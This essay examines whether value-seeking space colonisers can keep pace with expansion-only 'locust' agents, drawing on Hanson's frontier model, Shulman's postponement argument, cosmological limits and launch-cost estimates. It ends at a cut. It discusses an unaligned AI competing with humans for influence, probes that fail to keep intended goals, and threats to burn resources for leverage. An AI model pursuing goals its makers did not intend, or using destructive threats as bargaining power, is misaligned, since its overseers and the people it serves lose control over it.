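# Can value-seeking agents survive competition with expansion-only agents in space colonisation?

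## The two kinds of coloniser and what they compete for

Space colonisation here means the spread of a civilisation from its home star to other stars and then to other galaxies. If several civilisations attempted it, or one split into factions with different aims, they would compete for the same stars. The researcher Carl Shulman illustrates the problem with two advanced civilisations that begin to colonise at about the same time, from nearby starting points, with nobody else around. One turns star systems into homes for great numbers of people who lead happy and interesting lives. Shulman calls its members Eudaimonians, from the Greek word for flourishing. The other cares only about enlarging its territory as fast as possible, and produces little or negative welfare along the way.

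Competition affects how much of the universe the Eudaimonians can turn into good lives. They might lose nearly all of it to a faster neighbour. They might keep pace, but only by using most of their resources to expand. Or they might get half of the universe and waste little of it, which for them would be about half as good as having no neighbour.

### Two kinds of agent

A value-seeking agent wants resources to make something it values, such as good lives. It expands as a means to that end, and at some point it would like to stop using resources for expansion. An expansion-only agent wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible, so it would not save a star for later use.

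The expansion-only agent differs from the paperclip maximiser, a stock figure in writing about artificial intelligence that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. However worthless its product, the paperclip maximiser needs matter left over at the end to make it, and in that respect it resembles the Eudaimonians. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the difference in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* Suppose a coloniser arrives in a new galaxy and could reach the next one 1% faster by burning the whole of this one. The expansion-only agent would do it at once, but the paperclip maximiser would think it crazy, since the galaxy could have become paperclips. A Eudaimonian and a paperclip maximiser therefore have something to bargain over, because both would rather keep the galaxy, while the expansion-only agent has no use for the resources saved.

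Carlsmith, like Shulman, calls expansion-only agents "locusts". During the talk he came to regret the word, which he called biasing, and tried "power maximizer" instead. "Locusts" also wrongly suggests that these agents are unintelligent. Any agent that crosses intergalactic space has to build spacecraft, and Carlsmith thinks the worrying version has the full power of a superintelligence behind it.

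Real colonisers would probably fall somewhere between the two types. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) described colonists with different "personalities", some inclined to plunder their surroundings as fast as they can and others to develop them sustainably. He argued that the mix would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

### Oases, probes and the frontier

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from an earlier paper by the same economist, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998). It describes space as nearly empty except for scattered "oases", places with usable resources, such as stars. A coloniser sends "seeds" to an oasis. Each seed that survives the journey grows a colony, which builds and launches seeds of its own. The frontier is the moving outer edge of this process. Hanson also assumed that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, reasoning that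 nobody could easily enforce a property claim on an untouched star against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

The seeds in most of this literature are replicating probes, automated craft that build copies of themselves from material at the destination and send them on. A probe doesn't need to carry a population, only enough machinery to start an industry and instructions for what that industry should eventually make. The two kinds of agent could send nearly identical probes that differ only in their instructions.

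### The reachable universe

The colonisers compete for a finite number of galaxies. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, nothing launched today can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, for a signal travelling at light speed. He calls the region within the limit the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can currently see, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

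Probes travel slower than light, so they can't reach as far. If a frontier advances at a constant fraction *f* of light speed, its final radius is *f* times 16.5 billion light years, and the volume inside is proportional to the cube of *f*. At a tenth of light speed, a coloniser reaches a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. These limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe accelerates forever. Ord warns that this is not settled, and without the acceleration the limits may not hold. Competition would be very different without an outer boundary, because the lead from even a tiny difference in speed would keep growing indefinitely.

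A coloniser with no rivals has little reason to hurry. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. Even a delay of 50 million years would lose only 1% of the total. He concludes that a year's wait would make up for this loss if it improved what the civilisation did in each galaxy by one part in five billion. When there is a rival, under the first-arrival rule, a coloniser that delays a year also loses whatever its rival takes in that year.

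Not every value-seeking agent would want all the space it could reach, because the farthest colonies could never report home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how far away a new colony can be and still get a signal home. The outward journey uses up part of the time before the expansion of the universe cuts the colony off from home, which leaves less time for the signal to return. If the frontier moves at speed *v* (as a fraction of light speed) and *R* is the farthest distance it could reach at light speed, the frontier finally reaches a distance of *vR*, but colonies can report home only from within *vR*/(1 + *v*). At 26% of light speed, half of the final volume lies beyond that distance, and the share rises to seven-eighths as the speed approaches that of light.

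An agent that cares only about its home galaxy might harvest distant stars to fortify its home or run calculations about it. Beyond the line, nothing can ever help or inform the people at home, so this motive disappears. Olson infers that such an agent would stop there. In most of the reachable universe, then, the expansion-only agent competes only with agents that value distant lives or objects, such as paperclips, for their own sake.

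### What it costs to enter the race

Starting to colonise other galaxies may take surprisingly few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what a civilisation in one solar system would need to send a probe to every galaxy in reach. They assumed only technology that known physics allows and that nature or existing engineering has at least partly demonstrated.

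Their power source is a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, made by dismantling Mercury. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels' energy lifts material into orbit, the material is made into more collectors, and these beam power back to speed up the mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process, dismantling Mercury takes only about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

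The payload is a self-copying machine, the replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at 30 grams. They arrived at this by analogy with living things: the smallest acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. As an upper limit they took 500 tonnes, from a detailed design of 1980. Fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns supply the initial speed, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. That fuel still dominates its mass, since by the relativistic rocket equation

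initial mass ÷ final mass = exp[ artanh(Δ*v*/*c*) ÷ (*I*/*c*) ]

where Δ*v* is the speed to be shed, *c* the speed of light and *I* the effective exhaust speed of the rocket. Fission gives an *I*/*c* of about 0.04. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes a probe of some 31 tonnes.

Armstrong and Sandberg also allowed for losses to intergalactic dust and rounded the masses up. The launch times below assume the swarm devotes its entire output to the project.

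| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass per probe (30 g replicator) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

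The six hours in the title is the worst-case time for the small replicator. The large one takes thousands of years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's for two reasons. Armstrong and Sandberg took their density of galaxies from *A Map of the Universe*, by J. R. Gott and colleagues, which counts only bright galaxies, about 170 billion of them in the observable universe. They also assumed that probes coast the whole way, gradually slowed by cosmic expansion. A probe launched at half of light speed would travel about 4 billion light years, whereas a frontier that stopped to refuel and kept up the same average speed would reach about 8 billion, enclosing more than eight times the volume. Refuelling would also put more generations of colonies between the founders and the edge.

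The energy budget has a large margin for error, as the 500-tonne case shows. The dust estimate has much less, because the number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of dangerous particles. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design, and say that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

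The calculation also covers only the resources needed to reach every galaxy when nobody else is trying to get there first. It does not estimate how much two colonisers might use to beat each other. It does remove one possible worry for the value-seeker, because if a few hours of one star's output can seed billions of galaxies, simply taking part will not use up the resources meant for good lives.

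### Three things "survive" can mean

People who disagree about whether value-seeking agents survive this competition sometimes have different outcomes in mind. One is that value-seeking agents still hold some of the colonies at the frontier. Another is that they keep a share of the resources. A third is that what they value, such as good lives, actually comes to exist.

An agent can manage one of these and fail at another. Colonists who stay at the frontier for ever by using all their resources for the next launch never realise any value. If faster rivals confined the Eudaimonians to a sphere with a radius of one billion light years, the Eudaimonians would lose the frontier completely and hold about one part in 4,500 of the affectable universe, but on Ord's count they would still have more than four million galaxies. That would be a catastrophe compared with what was possible, though a triumph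 compared with having nothing.

A simple identity keeps the quantities apart:

value realised = share claimed × fraction not burned × fraction turned to what is valued

The unit is what the agent would get if it held the whole reachable universe and wasted none of it. "Burned" refers to burning the commons, Hanson's metaphor for using resources to colonise faster when they could have gone to something valued. If the Eudaimonians claim half of everything, burn a fifth of their share on speed and devote nine-tenths of the remainder to good lives (the other tenth might go to defence), they achieve 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the maximum.

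Burning more resources may bring a larger share, but it leaves a smaller fraction of that share unburned. If a value-seeker goes from burning 10% of its holdings to burning 19%, it keeps 81% instead of 90%, so it gains only if the extra speed enlarges its share by more than a ninth. An expansion-only agent has no use for unburned resources, so it will burn any amount of fuel for any gain in speed.

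### Two ways to lose

Value can disappear from this identity by two quite different routes, and Carlsmith complains that people too often run them together.

Competition causes mutual waste when it leaves every party worse off, by its own values, than some available alternative would. Suppose two value-seeking agents would split the universe evenly if both held back, and each would realise 0.5. If both race, they still split it evenly but use up a fifth of it in racing, so each gets 0.4. If only one races, it takes nine-tenths and ends up with 0.72, while the other gets 0.1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with less than if both had held back. An agreement to hold back would prevent this, and since everyone gains from it, the only reason to want it to fail is the hope of cheating. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could make commitments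 stable enough to hold, though he grants that this is easier said than done. Distance makes it harder because, by Olson's result, no home government could ever check on most of a fast-moving civilisation's colonies, so the commitment would have to be built into the probes.

The second route is a lasting advantage of one value system over another. If one of the two racers is an expansion-only agent, the 0.5 on offer for mutual restraint gives it no reason to hold back, because burning is part of what it wants. The value-seeker can race, or it can hold back and lose most of its share, but it cannot secure the other agent's restraint by promising its own. Carlsmith compares the expansion-only agent to a leopard, with which it makes no sense to cooperate. An agent that cared only about the extent of its territory, and not about the pace of consumption, might accept extra galaxies in return for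 slowing down, but the full expansion-only agent wants the pace as well. Agreements to limit weapons fail for the same reason. Two ordinary rivals can agree to smaller arsenals, but on Carlsmith's picture the expansion-only agent enjoys building them.

Carlsmith describes this second route as a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy any rival's strategy. Copying a paperclip maximiser looks easy, because a value-seeker can do everything it does and build something else at the end. But the winning strategy against an expansion-only agent might include burning the things the value-seeker wants. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians can copy nearly all of that strategy and delay their own aims until the race is over, while losing almost no speed. In Hanson's model, whoever sustains the highest speed eventually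 holds the frontier, regardless of what they consume to do it.

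## The case that value-seekers can keep pace

In 2012, Shulman addressed the problem that Hanson had raised in 1998. He argued that in our universe value-seeking agents ("Eudaimonians") would be almost exactly as competitive as expansion-only agents ("locusts"), because they can expand at near-maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to producing welfare. Before that, both groups would build much the same factories and burn much the same fuel.

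If this argument succeeds, it applies to any value that can be postponed, whether worthless or good. A paperclip maximiser can postpone its paperclips as easily as the Eudaimonians can postpone happy lives. The argument is weaker for an agent that cares how it behaves while expanding, such as one that refuses to dismantle planets with life on them, because it can't put off its scruples until the competition is over.

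### The weight of an instruction

Shulman estimated how much the extra instruction to produce welfare eventually would slow a Eudaimonian probe. Any replicating probe needs an artificial intelligence to run the colonisation, astronomical observations to navigate by and a large library of technology. Together these might fill many exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the extra instruction might add one part in a billion. The engines, factory and shielding could outweigh the data store by orders of magnitude, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then travel 9,999,999,999.99 light years while the locusts travelled 10,000,000,000.

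At close to light speed, that puts the Eudaimonians less than four days behind after a journey of ten billion years. Shulman expected chance to matter far more, since the distances between stars vary and meteorites or supernovae will destroy or delay some probes.

Both figures are guesses about machines that nobody has designed. They leave a wide margin for error, because an instruction a thousand times longer would, by the same reasoning, put the Eudaimonians ten light years behind at the end, while large galaxies are typically millions of light years apart. The argument is weaker on whether anyone could write the instruction. A billionth of an exabyte is one gigabyte, enough for the text of roughly a thousand long books. One reader asked Shulman what would happen if welfare had no compact description. Shulman answered that choosing the goal is a separate problem, and that a civilisation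 able to build fast probes should be able to encode whatever goal it chose.

He also suggested that the founders could avoid this difficulty by instructing the probe to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier. That instruction takes little storage however complicated the orders are, and the founders can keep thinking about what they want after the probes have left. They would have a deadline, because cosmic expansion eventually cuts the farthest colonies off from home. For a frontier moving at 99% of light speed, Ord's figure for the size of the affectable universe implies that orders for the outermost colonies must leave home within about 165 million years. However, a rival might deceive a waiting probe with forged orders.

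### Why the universe has to be finite

Shulman conceded that any speed penalty would be too much in an endless universe full of unclaimed resources. In his example, the two civilisations start 10 light years apart. A penalty of one trillionth hardly matters by the time the probes have gone 10 billion light years, but it becomes overwhelming over a trillion trillion light years. The faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything, though the slower side might keep a sphere billions of light years across.

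The accelerating expansion of space ends the race long before that. With a penalty of a trillionth, the locusts would need to travel 10 trillion light years before their lead equalled even the original 10-light-year gap, which is about 600 times the radius of the affectable universe. Shulman can therefore derive that the handicap is negligible from his estimate of the penalty and the cosmological limit on the affectable universe, without assuming it separately. He did not calculate the shares needed to determine how large a penalty the Eudaimonians could tolerate.

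The limit also restricts natural selection, which needs many generations to turn a slight advantage into dominance. But the Eudaimonians could lose even without an outside rival if some of their own probes lost the instruction through copying errors and kept expanding for ever. Shulman thought this unlikely because computers can compare redundant copies of a file and use error-correcting codes, which store extra data for detecting and repairing damage. He expected these methods to make significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth. This is another estimate, and it covers accidental corruption of the instruction, not a later decision by colonists to reinterpret it.

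### When to stop burning

Matching the locusts' speed also means matching some of their waste. In Shulman's extreme examples of burning the commons, locusts stuck behind the frontier might take apart a solar system to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up. They might also dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes and send the leading colonists advice that briefly raised the colonists' speed by a trillionth.

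The Eudaimonians would also burn some resources for speed. Early in the race, a small gain in speed can bring a great deal of territory, because each colony at the frontier may have a vast number of descendants. As long as the Eudaimonians expect to gain more resources than they burn, this increases the amount that eventually goes to good lives. The possible gain shrinks as free oases run out. Nobody who wanted to use the last oasis would burn it, since there would be nowhere left to go, and Shulman thought the Eudaimonians could cut back on wasteful speed-ups well before then.

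The other premises imply that burning stops being worthwhile at the end, because if territory is finite and the first to arrive keeps it, speed has no use once the territory is gone. The claim that the Eudaimonians could cut back *well before* the end needs the further assumption that extra resources add very little speed during most of the race.

This matters because the Eudaimonians' handicap includes both the weight of an instruction and whatever speed the locusts gain by burning resources that the Eudaimonians save. In Shulman's examples the gains are so tiny that the Eudaimonians lose almost nothing by declining them. If burning a galaxy gave a 1% increase in speed, as in Carlsmith's illustration, the Eudaimonians would probably have to burn theirs too. They might then keep pace with the locusts across billions of light years but have very little left to turn into good lives.

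### Hanson's reply

Hanson largely agreed in a comment on Shulman's argument. He wrote that those who control a large fraction of the initial frontier can end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources, provided they first compete as aggressively as everyone else. They should use an oasis for their own purposes only once it is too far behind the frontier to affect it much. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

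Hanson's version improves on Shulman's in one respect, because the Eudaimonians don't have to wait for the universe to fill up. Each oasis can switch to good lives once it has nothing more to contribute to the expansion. Another commenter expected colonies in the rear to keep contributing by sending research results and energy forward by laser, but light gains only one light year per century on a frontier moving at 99% of light speed. A signal sent from a hundred million light years behind would take ten billion years to arrive. Most of the settled region could therefore make the switch while the race was still going on.

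Hanson also referred Shulman to his earlier work on colonists who stay behind, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which imagines what would happen if every colonist cared only about the leading edge. Far behind it, most oases would hold failed seeds and abandoned colonies. The best resources would be gone, which Hanson compared to a wildfire burning the kindling but leaving the tree trunks standing. But colonists can occasionally divert a tiny fraction of the resources at these oases to staying put and still remain competitive for a long time. Selection works against this only weakly, and if settlers remained at only a few oases, their descendants could soon repopulate the neighbouring ones.

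On this account, a group's eventual share of a region depends on its share of the passing frontier and how often it left settlers behind. This could favour value-seekers. Suppose they make up a tenth of the frontier and leave settlers at every oasis they reach, while their expansion-only rivals do so at one in fifty. Multiplying each group's share of the frontier by its settlement rate gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the value-seekers and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for their rivals. If the settlers then spread into the empty oases in proportion to these figures, the value-seekers end up with about 85% of those oases.

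The numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on expansion-only agents losing interest in what they leave behind, which favours the value-seekers. Shulman's locusts instead stay and burn what remains, however poor their chances of rejoining the race. Even if they left, the value-seekers would inherit whatever the locusts couldn't burn quickly, and that amount depends on how fast anyone can use up a star. Hanson also assumed that settlers can repel invaders indefinitely, because conquest takes more resources than it yields.

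### Goals, defence and motive

A more sceptical commenter accepted that probes with some purpose beyond reproduction might not lose completely, especially if luck or an early launch outweighed the handicap. But he thought Shulman was also assuming that the probes' goals would not mutate into something more competitive, that settlers could defend their oases using few resources, and that someone would build the probes despite gaining nothing from happiness so far away.

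Shulman answered the concern about mutation with the error correction already described. On defence, he pointed to the great distances between stars and then offered a fallback. A civilisation might prefer to use a star's energy over trillions of years, since computation takes less energy at the low temperatures of the far future. If it couldn't hold the star that long, it could use the energy quickly instead. An oasis that is safe only for a while would therefore still be worth having, though the Eudaimonians would lose the extra lives that waiting would have made possible. The fallback fails if attackers arrive before the settlers switch from expansion to welfare, since the settlers would have spent resources on expansion without producing any welfare.

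Shulman thought that launching the first probes would require enormous resources, and that people would be unlikely to support a plan to create probes that only expanded. Probes with a purpose could offer their backers more. Nearby colonies could help defend the home system and send back resources, while more distant ones could send information. Even probes too far away to send anything back could create things that the backers valued. The commenter doubted that shipping matter between stars would ever be worthwhile. Shulman replied that cargo could travel home on slow orbits over millions of years, and that a colony could send back the mass of Jupiter by using a moderate part of it as fusion fuel.

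Armstrong and Sandberg's later estimate that the launches would take only a few hours of one star's energy output weakens the point about mobilisation. If so little energy is needed, a small faction could send expansion-only probes without persuading anyone else. The faction would still need a reason to want such probes, and Shulman's reasons for giving them a further purpose would still apply. But one launch might be enough, so most people's opposition would offer limited protection.

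The commenter also questioned whether the result would be good even if the strategy worked. The probes might be sentient and experience something like starvation when they ran out of energy. Private investors might pay for simulated worlds in which other minds suffered for their entertainment. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so any suffering among them would be small compared with the welfare that whole star systems could later produce. He expected people to prefer simulated actors who only appeared to suffer, and thought a passionate minority could create enough happiness to offset the remaining suffering using few resources. The commenter conceded that he might have been somewhat too pessimistic.

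### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's plan applies a more general idea about competition between agents with different goals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an "unaligned" AI, one that doesn't share human goals, controls the rest. He asked whether humans could expect to shape 99% of the universe.

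The researcher Jessica Taylor gives a reason to think they could. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's 1%, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then each ends up with as much as the AI, and together they have 99%. This assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that the group can decide how to use later. Shulman's probes that wait for orders would be gathering influence of this kind.

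The assumption is easy to believe for ordinary accumulation. In Christiano's example, an AI working for humans copies everything its rival does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. But if agents gain from working with others who share their values, a minority can't copy a majority, because it has fewer allies. This limit is close to Hanson's condition that the value-seekers must start with a large part of the frontier.

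Taylor's argument also concerns unit-sum games, in which the players' gains always add up to the same total. A colonisation race isn't unit-sum if the racers use up what they are competing for. Christiano acknowledged that faster colonisation would give access to more resources, but considered the effect small because our decisions change the timetable by decades while astronomical events take billions of years. This reasoning covers a civilisation that starts a little late, but not a lasting difference in speed between two rivals or the resources they would use up trying to beat each other.

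He listed eleven ways in which copying could fail.

| Possible failure | Why one side might be unable to copy the other | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AIs but can't give them human goals | The most important failure |
| Drift over generations | Successors want different things from their predecessors | Important historically, but a lesser worry for him |
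| Institutions | Organisations with some aims are easier to make effective | A real problem, smaller than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | A rival can threaten the living people an AI is meant to serve | Storing people for later revival would work, and is very unlikely to be necessary |
| Manipulation | A rival can change what those people want | Defensible, though isolation may cost too much |
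| Unequal persuasion | Some values are easier to argue people into | More important than fragility |
| Bargaining | Some agents can make threats that others can't | Unsure, possibly a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some agents don't mind risking destruction | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | Agents with explicit goals combine more easily | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Influence may run through simulated civilisations | Strange, but no obvious failure |
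| Other preferences | Some agents spend resources on the present or have scruples | Probably small, with low confidence |

Christiano and Shulman disagree about the first failure. Shulman treated encoding a goal as something any civilisation with fast probes could do, whereas Christiano thinks not giving capable machines the intended goals is the most likely reason for strategy-stealing to fail. If the Eudaimonians could build a probe that expands but couldn't build one that reliably switches to welfare, it wouldn't matter how much storage the instruction needed.

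Bargaining and recklessness matter in space because expansion-only agents don't mind burning resources. Christiano described a world in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy that strategy. Similarly, expansion-only agents could threaten to burn a disputed region without losing anything they value, while value-seeking agents would be threatening to destroy what they hoped to use.

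The last failure he described shows why postponement has to be nearly complete. If the AI with 1% of the world put everything into the future and humans put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI might end up with about a tenth of the influence. He called this a one-time advantage and said the majority might even recover its loss by taxing savers. In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai thought this too relaxed, since even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. He added that people may fail to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Dai also pointed out that "assumption" covers two claims: that one can capture a fair share of influence, and that having the influence leads to a good outcome. Shulman's plan works only if both are true.

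Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He also observed that a majority that can stop a harmful minority doesn't have to copy it.

### What the argument needs

For the Eudaimonians to keep pace and still have something to show for it, several things have to be true:

- The instruction, with any hardware it needs, slows a probe so little that the gap stays small over the whole reachable universe.
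- The expansion of space keeps accelerating, so that the race has an end.
- Beyond some point, burning more resources buys almost no extra speed or territory.
- Builders can give a probe a goal that it will act on after the switch, and the goal survives every generation of copying out to the frontier.
- Settlers can hold an oasis, at less than the cost of taking it, for long enough to use it.
- Value-seekers launch early enough, and in large enough numbers, to hold a substantial part of the initial frontier.

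## The case that the frontier selects for speed

Shulman worked out what each of two civilisations could do. In 1998, Hanson had asked what sort of behaviour would still exist at the frontier after colonists had been spreading for a very long time. By then, anyone slower than the fastest sustainable pace would have fallen behind, including value-seekers who stopped to enjoy their oases, even if nobody had defeated them. He concluded that the colonists in front would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

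Hanson wrote the paper to improve on astronomers' reasoning about aliens. In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis had argued that limits to growth would weed out materialistic civilisations and leave the galaxy to ethical and spiritual ones. Hanson also reasoned from selection, but got nearly the opposite result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi counts Hanson's scenario among the futures that almost nobody would choose but competition could bring about anyway. Assadi's precedent is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it.

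### One generation of colonists

In Hanson's cycle of seeds and colonies, three quantities determine how many of a colony's seeds succeed:

- *R* is the stock of resources the colony has built up by launch, after paying for its launching facilities. It rises the longer the colony stays.
- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed. Faster seeds cost more, and so do "harder" ones, meaning those better able to survive the flight.
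- *A* is mortality, the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive on average. It rises with distance.

The colony can afford *R*/*C* seeds, and one in *A* of them gets through. The number that reach the next stop is therefore

*G* = *R* / (*C* · *A*)

which Hanson calls generational growth. If a colony can pay for a million seeds and one in 100,000 survives, *G* is 10.

The time between landings, *T*, is the stay at the oasis plus the flight. If each flight covers a distance *x*, the colonists advance at an average speed of *x*/*T*. They can raise this speed by leaving earlier, but then they have fewer resources for seeds. They can also fly farther between stops and lose more seeds on the way, or put more resources into each seed to make it faster and launch fewer.

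### Why the fastest end up in front

Suppose that every colony at the edge has a *G* of 10. These colonists produce more descendants than they need to hold their position. Some of them could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim a little farther and lose more. Those who do so pull ahead, and unless they die out they become the new edge. The same opportunity then exists for their descendants, until nobody has any growth to spare. Hanson's condition for a stable leading edge is therefore

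maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1

At the maximum speed, *G* normally equals exactly 1, so on average only one of a frontier colony's seeds founds a new colony, however many it launches. This happens even if nobody wants it, because any colony with a surplus could have exchanged it for more speed.

Hanson also derived the best time to leave. In simplified notation, his result is

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *m*/*g*

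where *w* is the speed of the frontier, *v* the speed of the seeds, *m* the fraction of seeds lost per light year towards the end of the flight, and *g* the growth rate of the colony's resources at launch. The first term on the right is the flying time per light year. The other is the time that colonies need to make up their losses. If seeds fly at 90% of light speed, 1% of them die per light year and resources grow by 10% a year, each light year costs an extra tenth of a year and the frontier moves at about 83% of light speed.

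Hardness is extremely valuable because so many seeds die. If the same fraction of surviving seeds are lost in each light year, survival falls exponentially with distance, and making seeds twice as penetrating reduces *A* to its square root. A colony that needs a trillion plain seeds would need only a million tougher ones, or a thousand if it doubled their penetration again. The first doubling would be worth up to a million times as many resources per seed.

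This suggests that a small technical advantage could outweigh substantial consumption. By the same arithmetic, a colony that launches a trillion seeds could give up a tenth of them and make up the loss with seeds only 0.4% more penetrating. Value-seekers with slightly better shielding could therefore consume the resources for that tenth without falling behind. Hanson excluded this possibility by assuming that everyone has the same technology. He defended the assumption in his 2008 chapter on the frontier, arguing that little would be left to discover after a million years of research.

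### Life behind the edge

Bad luck makes some colonists late, and as the frontier moves on, most of the settled universe eventually lies far behind it. Hanson therefore wanted to know how the latecomers would behave. He gave each landing place a value, *U*, equal to the best a colony there can achieve:

*U* = the maximum of *G* × *Q* × *U*′

Here *Q* is the chance that a seed finds its target oasis unoccupied, and *U*′ is the value of landing at that next place and time. *Q* is 1 at the very edge, because nobody has arrived yet, and falls as the region fills up.

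Behind the leading edge, each generation is on average farther back and more numerous than the one before. Its colonies wait longer before launching and place less value on being near the front. They try poorer types of oasis and devote more resources to finding out which ones are still free. Their seeds also tend to fly more slowly.

Hanson found that colonists would wait indefinitely for an investment whose returns kept up with the frontier, but would discount returns that fell behind it. This kind of patience does not suit value-seekers, because the good lives they hope to create will mostly exist behind the frontier.

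The later chapter describes colonists who become more reckless as they fall behind. Hanson expected them to give up a moderate speed for a gamble between a much higher and a much lower one, because only an unlikely success could return them to the front. Shulman's locusts, whose rockets have almost no chance of success, are an extreme case.

Even so, colonists of this kind would not use everything. As a region fills up, a seed becomes less likely to find a vacant oasis. If a colony can send out at most a billion seeds, its lineage can't sustain itself once the chance of a successful landing falls below one in a billion, so a few oases are never colonised. A colony also won't accept growth below a certain rate, and it won't spend a long time extracting material from a star if it could be chasing the frontier instead.

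Hanson used these leftovers to suggest that a wave of colonists might once have passed through our neighbourhood. He cited a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. Colonists in a hurry might have had no use for the remaining light. This is only a possible explanation, since the stars would look the same if nobody had ever come.

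Slower agents content to collect starlight for billions of years could follow the fast colonists and live on what they ignored. A second wave that started from the same point and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume. Hanson mentioned such waves but did not model them, and he thought this was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. Value-seekers might lose the frontier and still get many stars, provided that the first wave leaves those stars alone.

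### What it costs to consume at the frontier

We can use Hanson's formula to estimate how much speed a colony would lose by keeping some of its resources to support good lives. He gave no such estimate, and the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose a frontier colony diverts a fraction *d* of its resources. To launch as many seeds as a rival that diverts nothing, it must wait until its resources have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*). If they grow at a rate *g*, then

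extra wait = −ln(1 − *d*) / *g*

If the colony's resources double every year, *g* is about 0.69. Diverting 10% then adds a wait of 0.105 ÷ 0.69 = 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. Without the diversion, the colony would stay for 50 years and then send its seeds 1,000 light years at 90% of light speed. The flight takes 1,111 years, so a generation lasts 1,161 years. The extra eight weeks slow the frontier by about 1.3 parts in 10,000.

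Over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy, this colony's descendants would fall 13 light years behind. Over 10 billion light years they would fall 1.3 million light years behind. The loss would be much greater if resources grew slowly:

| Share diverted | Speed penalty if resources double every year | Every 10 years | Every 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.012% | 0.12% |
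| 10% | 0.013% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.85% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 2.8% | 22% |

The slower growth rates matter because Hanson also finds that frontier colonists don't launch until growth has begun to slow. The relevant rate is the one at launch, which may be far below the rate in the colony's early years. Longer flights, however, reduce the slowdown. If the colony sent its seeds 2.5 million light years, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, the same eight weeks would slow it by only one part in 18 million.

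Shulman's strategy slows the frontier far less under the same formula. His Eudaimonians carry an instruction to create good lives later and divert no resources while they are at the frontier. If the instruction increases the resources needed for each seed by one part in a billion, the colony has to wait an extra twentieth of a second per generation, which slows the frontier by about one part in a trillion. Shulman proposed a slowdown of that size on other grounds. It is about a hundred million times smaller than the slowdown from diverting a tenth of the colony's resources at every stop.

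In Hanson's limiting case, even one part in a trillion is too much, because anything slower than the maximum eventually falls behind the edge. The limiting case applies to real colonists only to the extent that they would resemble those in the model.

### What selection needs

The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Colonists start with varied values, or their values change as they spread.
- Colonies are autonomous enough to act on the values they have.
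- Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it.
- Holding an oasis costs nothing worth counting.
- The process runs for enough generations that selection determines behaviour at the front.

Shulman broadly accepts the conditions about property and defence and relies on them. He denies that values must change as probes copy themselves, that colonies must choose their own goals, and that the race lasts long enough for a tiny disadvantage to matter.

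#### Variation

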